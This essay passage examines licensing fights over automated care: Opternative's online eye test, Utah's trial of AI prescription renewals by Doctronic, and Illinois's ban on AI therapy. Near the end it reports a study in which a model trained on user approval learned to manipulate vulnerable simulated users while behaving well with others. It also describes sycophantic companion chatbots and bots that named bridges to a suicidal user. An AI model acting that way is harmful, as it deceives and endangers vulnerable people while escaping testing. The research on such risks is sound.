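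FDA officials met Opternative on 15 June 2016, ten weeks after the complaint, and told the company that the agency had to evaluate the test's safety and effectiveness. Opternative kept selling the test. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017), sent on 30 October, told the company to stop immediately. The letter does not mention the optometrists, and Opternative (2018) maintained that it had worked with the agency since its first days, so the FDA might have acted without the complaint. But the timing suggests that the complaint at least made the FDA act sooner.

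The FDA objected that nobody had shown it evidence that the test was accurate and safe, but it did not find that the test was inaccurate or had hurt anyone. The company began the recall on 20 May 2019, almost three years after the meeting, and the FDA announced it that August. RegDataLab's *Z-2223-2019 Class II Ongoing* (2019), a copy of the FDA's recall data, gives the reason as "Lack of 510K clearance", not inaccuracy or injury. A 510(k) is the review in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale.

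Visibly then applied to the FDA with a different product. The agency received the application on 11 January 2022 and cleared the product on 12 August, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* record. The new software shows rings with a gap on one side, asks the user where the gap is, and reports whether each eye sees at least as well as 20/25, slightly below standard sharpness. It does not calculate a lens. Users can take the test while wearing glasses, so a doctor can use the result to judge whether the old prescription still works. The FDA cleared it only for adults aged 22 to 40, as an aid to a doctor who also has the patient's history. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *FDA approves online vision exam technology* describes it as a system for renewing prescriptions only when the patient's vision has not changed.

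The South Carolina court later called Opternative's test "FDA approved", which is misleading because the agency never cleared the refraction test that started the dispute. It did clear another test, but that is not the only one in use. According to a notice from Visibly, one of its sites offers a different version, which relies on an FDA policy from the Covid-19 emergency.

Still, the company produced evidence and the FDA let its test back on the market. The agency's *Product Classification* now lists digital acuity tests as exempt from 510(k) review, so a later competitor may not have to go through the same process.

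### How accurate online tests are

The trial behind the clearance compared the new test with a standard eye chart in 329 people. Innolitics, which republishes the FDA's summary, gives the error rates. Among eyes that saw 20/25 or better on the chart, the online test passed 85.5%. Among eyes that saw worse, it failed 78.8%. Together with the other published figures, this implies that about 15 of every 100 eyes in the trial had poor sight:

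| Per 100 eyes | Online test: pass | Online test: fail |
|---|---|---|
| Good sight on the chart (85) | 73 | 12 |
| Poor sight on the chart (15) | 3 | 12 |

A pass was therefore right about 96% of the time, and a fail only about half the time. This pattern of errors is fairly safe, because a mistaken fail sends someone to an optometrist unnecessarily, while a mistaken pass leaves someone with glasses that no longer fully correct their sight, which they may well notice.

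Calculating a new lens is harder. Better evidence on this comes from the Netherlands, where Easee sells a test much like Opternative's original. Wisse, Muijzer and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of an Independent Web-Based Tool for Measuring Visual Acuity*, compared its results with an optometrist's measurements of the same eyes in 100 healthy volunteers. The researchers, some of whom worked for Easee, treated a difference of more than half a dioptre as clinically significant. They had to replace the software partway through because it produced too many large errors.

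With the new software, the average difference between the online test and the optometrist's measurement was 0.13 dioptres for 104 eyes that were nearsighted or needed no correction. For the 17 farsighted eyes it was 0.50, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.89. The optometrist measured an average of 0.53 dioptres of farsightedness in those eyes and the online test measured 0.03, so the test missed nearly all of the farsightedness. Wisse and colleagues counted the 0.50 difference as within their limit, but the upper end of the interval is well outside that limit, and 17 eyes are too few to show whether the true difference is within it.

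Averages can also make a test look better than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. *Real world data on digital remote refraction in a healthy population*, a larger study of home testing by van der Zee, Jamal and colleagues, compared 6,386 measurements with conventional prescriptions. The average error for nearsighted people was only 0.01 dioptres, yet a third of their results were off by more than half a dioptre, as were two thirds of the results for farsighted people. According to *Behind the Paper*, the participants already saw well and were satisfied with their current glasses or contact lenses. The study left out people whose sight had changed, who have the most reason to want a new prescription.

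The optometrists were therefore right in 2016 to doubt that the software could handle farsightedness. How accurate optometrists themselves are is less clear, because both studies treated the conventional prescription as correct. Wisse and colleagues acknowledge that an optometrist's result also depends on the examiner's training and the patient's cooperation, so the optometrist's exam may account for some of the disagreement.

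### Whether people miss a diagnosis

None of these trials can show whether online renewal leaves disease undetected, since they tested healthy eyes or measured only sharpness of vision. No study seems to have measured this. Researchers would have to follow people who renewed online, find out how many skipped an examination they would otherwise have had, and examine them.

Neither side has offered numbers that settle the question. By its own count, the American Optometric Association reports that optometrists were the first to detect 301,000 cases of diabetes in 2018, but it does not show how many of those patients were young and healthy enough to have used an online test instead. Opternative pointed out that fewer than half of American adults have their eyes checked in a given year. People who would not have seen an optometrist anyway lose nothing by renewing a prescription online, but the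 company did not show that most of its customers were such people. All of them had held a prescription before, so they had probably seen an optometrist at some point.

The FDA's *TPLC* record for digital acuity tests lists one report of harm, from 2026. This is only slightly reassuring, because a person with undiagnosed glaucoma does not know there is anything to report. The cleared test's age limit of 40 is a better safeguard, because glaucoma, cataracts and macular degeneration are much more common in old age. Opternative had accepted people up to 55.

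The hazard is real, but nobody knows how large it is. It probably depends heavily on the user's age and how recently a doctor examined them.

### The South Carolina ban

South Carolina's legislature ratified the Eye Care Consumer Protection Law on 11 May 2016, five weeks after the complaint to the FDA and before the agency had met the company. The law forbids lens prescriptions that are based only on refractive error or generated by a "kiosk", which it defines broadly enough to include a phone app. It also requires lens prescriptions to expire within a year of the examination.

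The South Carolina Optometric Physicians Association lobbied for the bill. Powers (2018) says in *Court Refuses to Hear Case about Online Vision Test & Rx Service* that the optometrists' lobby also wrote it, but he was writing for the Institute for Justice, which represented Opternative. Governor Nikki Haley vetoed the bill, saying it would "stifle competition for the benefit of a single industry". On 19 May the legislature overrode the veto by 98 votes to 1 in the House and 39 to 3 in the Senate. Opternative then left the state because doctors there would no longer use its test.

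Optometrists who sell glasses and contact lenses stood to lose sales as well as examination fees. Opternative also had an interest in sales. It owned an online contact lens shop and had contracts with others, so a quick prescription could lead straight to a purchase.

Opternative sued on 20 October 2016, and the optometrists' association joined the case as a defendant. For years the dispute was over whether the company had the right to sue. A judge dismissed the case on that ground in January 2018, an appeals court revived it in 2021, and the South Carolina Supreme Court (2022) agreed that it could go ahead. The trial court then upheld the law. According to the American Optometric Association (2024), Judge Kristi Curtis ruled on 19 June 2024, on the association's motion. Opternative's *Notice of Appeal* (2024) dates the written order to 18 July.

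On 21 January 2026, all five justices of the state's Supreme Court upheld the ban. They applied the most lenient test, which requires only that a law be reasonably related to a legitimate aim and makes the challenger disprove every conceivable justification for it. The justices concluded from affidavits by Shipp and Mark Robinson, a neuro-ophthalmologist, that the law could protect health, but acknowledged that the same affidavits also supported the opposite conclusion. The ruling therefore does not establish that the ban has protected anyone's sight.

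Some evidence suggests that a narrower law would have been enough. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's policy was that an in-person examination is not always medically necessary before a doctor prescribes lenses. Ophthalmologists also perform examinations, so this position was not obviously self-serving. Robinson testified that eye doctors very rarely prescribe without an examination unless they have examined the patient within the past year. A law could have followed that practice by allowing online renewal after a recent examination, but the provisions in the ruling contain no such exception.

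The ban also affects only people who want to buy lenses. Someone who doesn't need glasses, or who keeps wearing an old pair, can legally go twenty years without an examination. The prescription requirement makes lens buyers have their eyes checked. That may do some good, but by Dallek's account it forces a healthy adult who buys contact lenses every year to have examinations twice as often as the optometrists' association recommended.

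Two weeks after the override, the state adopted a general Telemedicine Act that lets doctors treat patients remotely if they meet the same standard of care as in person. Opternative argued that the state had no reason to treat lenses differently. The court replied that in many other forms of telemedicine a doctor at least sees the patient in a photograph or on video, whereas a doctor using this test never sees the eye. This is the best argument for the ban, but it also supports requiring a photograph or video call instead. That might be enough for some problems, but it would not replace a full examination for glaucoma.

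A licensed doctor already had to approve each prescription, so an ordinary rule requiring human presence would have changed little. South Carolina bans prescriptions based only on the online test, even when a doctor approves them. The law has no waiver or scheduled review, so only the legislature can remove the ban, whatever new data show about the test's accuracy or the diseases it misses. The optometrists had this law written for the purpose, whereas the North Carolina dentists had stretched an old law to cover teeth whitening.

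South Carolina did not change its law after the FDA clearance in 2022. The company was operating in 35 states by the time of the 2026 ruling, but it is unclear whether the clearance had led any of them to loosen their rules. The justices ended by saying they were confident that legislators would keep reviewing the reasons for the ban as artificial intelligence and other technology develop.

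## Doctors and AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which software from Doctronic, a New York start-up, renews prescriptions for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. According to Medical Economics (2026), state officials called it the first programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. Doctors check every renewal at first and are meant to check fewer as good results come in.

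Unlike South Carolina's ban on online lens prescriptions, Utah's trial has a time limit and depends on evidence. But the state's Medical Licensing Board had no part in designing the trial, and three and a half months after it launched, the board asked the state to suspend it.

### The sandbox

Utah's legislature created an Office of AI Policy in 2024 to run a regulatory sandbox, which suspends chosen rules for a supervised trial of a new product. The agency that regulates the industry must also sign off before a rule is suspended, according to the Office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For medicine, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing. A trial lasts up to 12 months unless the Office extends it, and the Office can end it at any time.

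The law reserves prescribing for licensed people, so a renewal authorised by software would normally count as unauthorised practice. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a signed contract despite its title, commits the Division not to act against Doctronic for this. The Division also promised not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the doctor left to the software. Patients can still sue. The Office's FAQ describes the licensing standards for responsible doctors as "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the promise about discipline.

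The medical board only advises the Division, so it could not have shut Doctronic down with letters the way North Carolina's dental board shut down the teeth whiteners.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The service is for Utah residents who already have a prescription from a licensed provider for one of about 190 drugs. It can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a dose. The contract sets out the steps:

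1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside checking service.
2. The patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and matches the name to the patient.
3. The software looks the patient up in Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
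4. The software interviews the patient. It confirms the drug and dose, and asks what the drug is for, whether it works, and whether it causes side effects. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, allergies, symptoms, and recent changes in health or laboratory tests.
5. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the software approves it. It passes the case to a doctor if the answers conflict, the case is complicated or something looks unsafe.

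Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor's review. Doctronic says in *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* that the software also screens for drug interactions and allergies using First Data Bank, a drug database.

None of these steps requires the patient's medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but it doesn't reliably show whether the patient's kidneys are failing, whether she is pregnant, or whether a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week. The software has to get this information from the patient, who may forget it or not know that it matters.

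The list of drugs is the main protection against this. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Most of the remaining drugs are familiar, such as statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood pressure pills. But the original list also included blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat that can itself cause dangerous heart rhythms.

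The contract reduces doctors' involvement in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

This human-presence rule is supposed to end as the software proves reliable. The contract requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the software, but it doesn't set the rate of agreement needed to begin the next phase, which the state left to decide later.

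### The board's letter and the state's reply

The head of the medical board told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues learned of the trial from news reports (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). The state had more than ten weeks to tell them before the launch, since all the parties had signed the contract by 24 October 2025. Doctronic had even promised in its proposal to share its results with the board.

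The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), in its letter of 20 April, called renewals a task "reserved for properly licensed medical practitioners". It argued that each renewal requires a fresh judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for years. The board objected to the lack of consultation, accused the state of letting "AI or other financial motivations" override safety, and recommended suspending the AI renewals immediately, pending discussion.

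The letter cites no error rate or injured patient, and it names no drug that the software should not renew. A board concerned only with protecting its profession's work could have sent the same letter about a perfectly safe system. But the state had not yet given the board any results to cite.

Eleven of the Utah Medical Board's 14 members signed the letter, all of them doctors or physician assistants. Neither of the two members who represent the public signed it, but both were present on 21 May when the board voted unanimously to ratify it, according to the board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026). The vote makes it less clear that the signatures reflect a split between the profession and the public.

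The state answered within a day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the Division and the Office refused to suspend the trial because a doctor was still approving every renewal. They wrote that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that the state had adopted many of their suggestions. They invited the board to examine the data as it arrived, comment on future proposals and recommend specialists. They also suggested that the members had broken the open-meetings law by writing the letter outside a public meeting, and the vote in May was presumably meant to fix the problem.

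The refusal made sense for phase one. While doctors were checking everything, suspension would have prevented little harm, and it would have stopped the data that could show whether the board was right. But the refusal was a weaker response to the board's main worry about what would happen when the doctors stopped checking.

The state also denied any interest in the outcome and said it did not promote private companies. Yet the Utah Department of Commerce titled its January press release *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), and the Office lists fostering innovation among its objectives. An office that exists partly to help new products reach the market has reasons to want a trial to succeed. Perrone reports that the five specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors.

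### What doctors' associations and Public Citizen want

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine specialists and medical students, wrote to the board on 25 June. It asked the board to oppose renewals without a doctor's approval until independent evidence showed them to be safe, effective and fair. It wanted peer-reviewed tests on varied groups of patients that measured whether the software misses important problems as well as how often it agrees with doctors.

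The College's letter is more useful than the board's because Doctronic could collect most of the evidence it asks for. But the College also says that AI should "complement, not supplant" doctors' decisions, and it wants "appropriate physician oversight" even after that evidence has been collected. If that means a doctor must approve each renewal, no trial result would be enough for the College to accept renewals by AI alone. At a board meeting in June, a representative of the Utah Medical Association likewise said that AI should not replace care, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

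The American Medical Association has complained about how much time doctors spend on renewals. Doctronic's proposal quotes a 2024 article from the association, "Physicians can save 2 hours a day with annual prescription refills", which calls the time spent on refills "enormous". Doctors who write prescriptions for a year at a time still make the decision, but less often, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that every refill needs a doctor's reassessment.

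Doctors have less reason to defend renewals than optometrists had to defend eye examinations, since many seem to see renewals as a chore they would gladly give up. They have more to fear from the precedent, because Doctronic told the state that its AI could handle "a significant share of routine care", which would include work they are paid for.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group with no licence to protect, also supported suspension. In a letter of 13 May, Public Citizen (2026) argued that the trial had started before anyone had good independent evidence, and that patients might be unable to find out who was responsible for a mistake. It also warned that busy doctors may approve whatever the software recommends. Its support makes it harder to dismiss the board's objections as self-interest. But like the board, it had no evidence of harm, and it asked the state to defer to the board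 on medical questions.

The warning about rubber-stamping weakens both sides' arguments. If doctors approve renewals without checking them, their high rate of agreement with the software doesn't show that it is safe, and a rule that a doctor must approve every renewal doesn't protect patients much. Public Citizen's more practical suggestion was to require records of when doctors overrule the software, which would help to show whether they are checking.

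Academic critics were less hostile to the trial itself. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) found that the trial had "meaningful safeguards" but described the contract as unclear about Doctronic's responsibility for injuries. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone that he did not oppose AI prescribing if it had to meet standards like those for human doctors.

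### The first results

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second doctor then reviewed the case. At least one doctor accepted 97% of the recommended renewals.

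For 1,000 requests, those rates give:

| What happens | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| Software recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| Software recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
| Software passes the case to a doctor, who thinks that was right | 193 |
| Software passes the case to a doctor, who thinks it was overcautious | 87 |

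The main concern is the 22 among the 720 recommended renewals, though they can't be counted as injuries, because a doctor who wants a blood test may well renew the drug once the result arrives. In phase one, the doctor can ask for the test before the patient gets the pills. In phase two, all 720 would go straight to the pharmacy, and doctors would find the 22 afterwards. In phase three, doctors who sampled 5% to 10% of the renewals would see one or two of the 22.

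The 97% agreement rate is also too high, because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had hesitated. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate but never lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the 655 approvals, they would probably have questioned some of them.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a better defence of the software. The Office told the board that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other. If that holds up, much of the 9% may be ordinary variation between doctors.

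The Utah Office of AI Policy reported on the trial's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that after about three months it knew of no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had used a published scale to rate the disagreements between its software and the doctors, and rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside firm had tried to make the system misbehave (red teaming) and found potential vulnerabilities. The Office concluded that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard limits stopped the system from supplying controlled drugs. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience and service in several languages.

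Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases behind the percentages, although Fierce calls the sample small. If it was 250 requests, the number of patients planned for phase one, the software would have recommended about 180 renewals. Even if one renewal in 200 led to serious harm, there would be a 41% chance of seeing no serious harm in 180. Because a doctor had approved each renewal, a clean record would measure the safety of the software and the doctor together, an arrangement that phase three would not use.

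### What agreement with the company's doctors cannot show

Doctronic's own doctors did the reviews. They may have been honest, but their employer needed high agreement to reach the next phase. The state has since begun an independent review.

Independent reviewers would solve only part of the problem, because the doctors judged each renewal on information the software had gathered. This measure is therefore worst at finding the errors the board feared most. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay, the software and the doctor would both approve the renewal, and it would count as a success. Alan Smith, the board's chair, made a similar point at the May meeting.

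Doctors may also trust a recommendation too readily, which researchers call automation bias. In a stronger test, a doctor would decide from the patient's full medical record without seeing the software's recommendation, and researchers would then compare the two. Following patients for several months would be better still, because two doctors and the software can all make the same mistake.

The software may also change. Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests now that doctors have called many of its escalations overcautious. That could spare some of the 87 patients in the table a needless wait. But the 91% agreement rate comes from the more cautious version, so Doctronic would have to measure it again after loosening the system. The Office wrote in a data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, that "we aren't rushing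 to see that happen".

Doctronic's proposal relied on its earlier study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the software's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. The company's founders were among the authors. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, so the study doesn't show how well the software can judge whether someone should stay on a heart drug for another three months.

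### How well doctors do it

The board described renewals as careful reassessments, but according to the Office's memorandum, a doctor covering for a colleague and working through a queue of requests may barely look at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose earlier records they typically can't see. Utah pharmacists can supply up to 30 days of a patient's usual non-controlled drug, or the quantity last dispensed, without asking a doctor.

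Requiring full records from Doctronic alone would therefore hold the software to a standard that many people doing the same work don't meet. The Office also presented the opposing argument. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them, while the software can do neither. Past records are also most useful in long-term treatment, which is what Doctronic handles.

The memorandum doesn't give the rate at which doctors wrongly renew prescriptions, and the Office acknowledges that national data on how closely doctors review each renewal are limited, so the human error rate is unknown. The software might be an improvement if doctors wrongly renewed 5% of prescriptions, but much worse if they wrongly renewed 0.1%. Independent doctors could estimate the rate by reviewing a sample of ordinary human renewals in Utah alongside Doctronic's.

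Delay also does harm. The Office and Doctronic both cite an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, another founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including its cost. Faster renewals wouldn't help patients who can't afford a drug or don't want to take it, so they could prevent only some of those deaths.

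### What the objections changed

The state never suspended the trial, but it did change it. The memorandum, dated 6 May, proposed new safeguards for drugs that members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly criticised:

- Doctronic should stop renewing flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs.
- Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, the software should ask about bleeding, planned procedures and painkillers that add to the risk. Any worrying answer should send the case to a doctor. Patients should also see a doctor after about 90 days and have current laboratory results on file.
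- Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, should see a doctor after 60 days and then every three months.
- Patients on chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug, should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

According to the same memorandum, the drug list excludes anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring, but two of these proposals require laboratory results for drugs that were on the list. The critics had found a real gap by naming particular drugs, which the letter of 20 April had not done.

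The Office also found that Doctronic's terms of service denied any liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. It proposed deleting the denial and lifting the limit for renewals. Mello had questioned the company's accountability in March, so the concern did not come only from the medical board.

Critics wanted the Office to require Doctronic to retrieve a patient's medical record or arrange a free video appointment before renewing any prescription. The Office instead preferred that Doctronic recommend these steps and note the reason when a patient refuses. It worried that a strict requirement would exclude people without a regular doctor, who made up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. But those people could also have used the free video appointment, which weakens this argument.

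The Office confirms in its FAQ that Doctronic's list no longer includes flecainide or butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. It also describes a stricter test for leaving phase one. Originally, 250 prescriptions of any kind were enough, so the software could have qualified to renew blood thinners based on good results with antihistamines. Now each group of medicines requires its own 250 prescriptions, and the Office must still approve the move. The original list has at least nine classes of drugs. If those are the groups, the whole list would require more than 2,000 reviewed prescriptions.

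The medical board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office and comments on new proposals. The board should have had roughly this role before the launch. The pilot was still in phase one in August 2026, seven months after it began. Its first term ran out in October, and the Office had said that any continuation would need a new decision.

### Nolla Health and the next pilots

In October 2026 Utah approved pilots for three more companies. Nolla Health's software goes further than Doctronic's, because it diagnoses acne and issues the first prescription. Adults send photographs of their face and answer questions, and the software chooses from a short list of creams and gels. The service starts at $4.99 a month, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026). It can't prescribe pills, and it blocks or refers patients who are pregnant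 or breastfeeding or who have severe acne.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the next stage, with 500 patients, doctors review prescriptions daily after the software issues them. After that, they check a weekly sample. The Office's FAQ describes a stricter first stage, in which two independent doctors must approve each prescription.

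A first prescription can be less risky than a renewal, since an unsuitable acne cream will usually do less damage than three more months of the wrong heart drug. The state also seems to have learned from its first attempt. Nolla says it worked with the medical board before launch, and the FAQ sets a pass mark, which Doctronic's contract lacked. Doctors must agree with at least 95% of the software's decisions, and the software must not miss any case it should have blocked. Doctronic has one figure below that threshold (91%) and one above it (97%), so the state will need to be clear about how it counts agreement. Nolla reports a figure of over 96%.

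Of the other two companies, August AI will renew prescriptions and Expect Fitness will design pelvic floor exercises for women. Neither pilot had begun by 8 October. Legion Health already had an agreement to renew prescriptions. Vaidya (2026) notes in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that the new pilots could eventually provide care without human review. The Office now plans to have outside evaluators vet new proposals as well.

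Federal law could still get in the way. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can't waive federal rules, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission. The FDA made Opternative stop selling its eye test on those grounds. It has signalled that it does not plan to intervene against Doctronic, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026)

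By June 2026 Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also passed laws creating sandboxes for AI in health care, and seven more states were considering them, according to the Brad Sherman Regulatory Conference's *Session 2 AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (2026). Utah may replace its one-off contracts with a general law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft language that the Office posted on 24 November for the 2027 session. The draft distinguishes between systems that only assist a clinician, systems that act under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the case, and systems that diagnose, treat or prescribe "without meaningful review". A review would count as meaningful only if a licensed provider evaluated the particular output for the particular patient before the patient received it, so approving a queue of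 renewals without reading them would not qualify.

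## Therapists and the Illinois ban on AI therapy

Utah has let software take over some of a doctor's work on a trial basis, but Illinois allows only licensed professionals to offer therapy. Under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect on 1 August 2025, a company that sells an AI therapist in the state can be fined up to $10,000 per violation. The Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers (NASW-Illinois) initiated the bill and campaigned for it.

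Chatbots have given dangerous answers to people in crisis. The best-known deaths involve companion and general-purpose chatbots, but the act applies most clearly to products that companies sell as therapy.

### What the act bans and allows

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054* defines therapy as services provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer these services to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts them. The professionals it lists include psychologists, social workers, counsellors, and marriage and family therapists. They may not let AI do any of the following:

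- make independent therapeutic decisions
- communicate therapeutically with clients
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
- detect emotions or mental states

Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping notes and finding referrals. Before using AI on a recorded or transcribed session for tasks such as writing notes, they must tell the client in writing and get written consent. Accepting a website's general terms does not count as consent.

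These limits go beyond the usual requirement that a human be present. A therapist can approve a treatment plan that software has drafted, but can't let the software talk a client through it, even while watching the conversation. The ban on detecting mental states applies with or without supervision, so it may rule out a program that warns a therapist when a client's messages sound suicidal.

The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help or educational materials that don't purport to offer therapy. *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, by levon003, concludes that chatbots offering spiritual support remain legal. That may read the exemption too broadly, because the act defines religious counselling as the work of clergy and other religious leaders. The act has no exemption for research or FDA-cleared products, and no waiver, expiry date or scheduled review.

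The bill's official history, the Illinois General Assembly's *HB1806* (2025), shows that a House committee amendment removed physicians from the list of licensed professionals. The committee may have wanted to exempt doctors from the limits on AI, which apply only to listed professionals. But read literally, the act now bars psychiatrists, who are physicians, from offering psychotherapy at all, an effect the committee almost certainly did not intend.

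The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations and sets each fine after a hearing, taking the degree of harm into account. The act doesn't give clients a right to sue.

### A therapy app and a general chatbot

Suppose two people with depression send the same messages to the same language model, one through an app that its maker advertises as an AI therapist and the other through ChatGPT. The app's maker is offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts, which the act clearly forbids.

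ChatGPT's position is less clear. OpenAI offers it as a general assistant, so the company could argue that it doesn't provide a mental health treatment service, or that ChatGPT's answers are self-help material. But a chatbot that coaches a user through a panic attack is arguably providing that service, whatever the company calls it. Baker Donelson's *Illinois Passes Extensive Law Regulating AI in Behavioral Health* points out that the act doesn't define "provide" or "advertise".

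Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association thinks such bans miss a large part of the problem. In Marketplace's *New Illinois law restricts the use of AI in psychotherapy*, Wright said the bans don't address people who go to ChatGPT or Character.AI for support. Companies market companion chatbots as a help with loneliness but state in the fine print that the chatbots are not a therapeutic aid. Wright added that these companies keep users by telling them what they want to hear, which is "the antithesis of therapy".

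The social workers reply that the act covers more than its critics think. According to NASW-Illinois' *NASW-IL Advocacy At Work* (2025), it applies to any chatbot that interacts with users "in a therapeutic manner", including by offering advice or emotional support. But NASW-Illinois' summary of "therapeutic communication" omits that the statutory definition covers only interactions in "a clinical or professional setting". The act also uses the term to limit what licensed therapists may let AI do, not in its ban on companies.

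Silverboard and Santana (2025), in *New Illinois Law Restricts Use of AI in Mental Health Therapy*, take a position in between, reading the ban as covering autonomous mental health chatbots that give recommendations about diagnosis, treatment or improvement. Bob Morgan, the bill's House sponsor, described a narrower target to Marketplace, bots "pretending to be a therapist". If that description is accurate, Wright is correct about what the act leaves out.

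### The social workers' campaign

Morgan told Marketplace that a group of social workers had asked him to look into AI therapy bots. NASW-Illinois' *NASW-IL Initiative HB 1806 Passes IL Senate Unanimously* (2025) describes the bill as the chapter's own initiative. Kyle Hillman, the chapter's legislative director, said "We named the bill". The act's initials, WOPR, are also the name of the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*. The House passed the bill 105–0 and the Senate 56–0.

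In its press release *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), the state licensing department (IDFPR) openly said that the act would protect the jobs of the state's thousands of mental health workers as well as keep patients safe from AI that isn't qualified to treat them. The release credits the act to collaboration between the department, legislators and the social workers' chapter.

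NASW-Illinois combined the same aims when it asked members to write to their legislators. Its *Protect the Future of Mental Health* describes a 14-year-old's suicide and warns that without the bill "the integrity of our profession will be at risk".

The campaign against chatbots also protected therapists from human competitors. The chapter says the act closes a loophole through which people without a licence, including some who had lost theirs, could offer therapy under another title. Clients have good reason to want protection from a therapist who has lost a licence, but the provision may also apply to life coaches, who have nothing to do with AI.

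Groups with no licences to protect were on the same side. The American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois supported the bill, and the Consumer Federation of America led a coalition that asked attorneys general and licensing boards in all fifty states to investigate chatbots posing as mental health professionals. This looks like a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists, with some members acting from self-interest and others from principle, although the social workers probably had both motives.

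Supporters were careless with at least one piece of evidence. The department said in its press release that a therapy chatbot recommended "a small hit of meth" to a fictional former addict. The chapter said a chatbot told a journalist it was acceptable to take methamphetamine before driving a cab. The story comes from an experiment in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model to win approval from simulated users, including a taxi driver named Pedro, so no real person received the advice.

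The experiment is still worrying. When only a small share of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. A developer who tested such a chatbot on ordinary users could easily miss the problem.

### Tests on suicidal and delusional users

Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) compared chatbots with human therapists in *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*. They used professional guidelines to work out what a good therapist should do, and wrote short messages from imaginary users with symptoms such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and mania. In one message, the user is convinced they are dead. In another, a user who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges in New York. A good reply would recognize the risk of suicide, but some chatbots just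 named bridges.

The 16 human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time. General language models did so less than 80% of the time, and commercial therapy bots about half the time. The models also showed more stigma towards people with alcohol dependence or schizophrenia than towards people with depression.

The therapy bots did poorly, which counts in the act's favour because they are the products it most clearly bans. But the test used isolated messages, whereas a therapist or an app may know a good deal about the person. The models tested are also long out of date.

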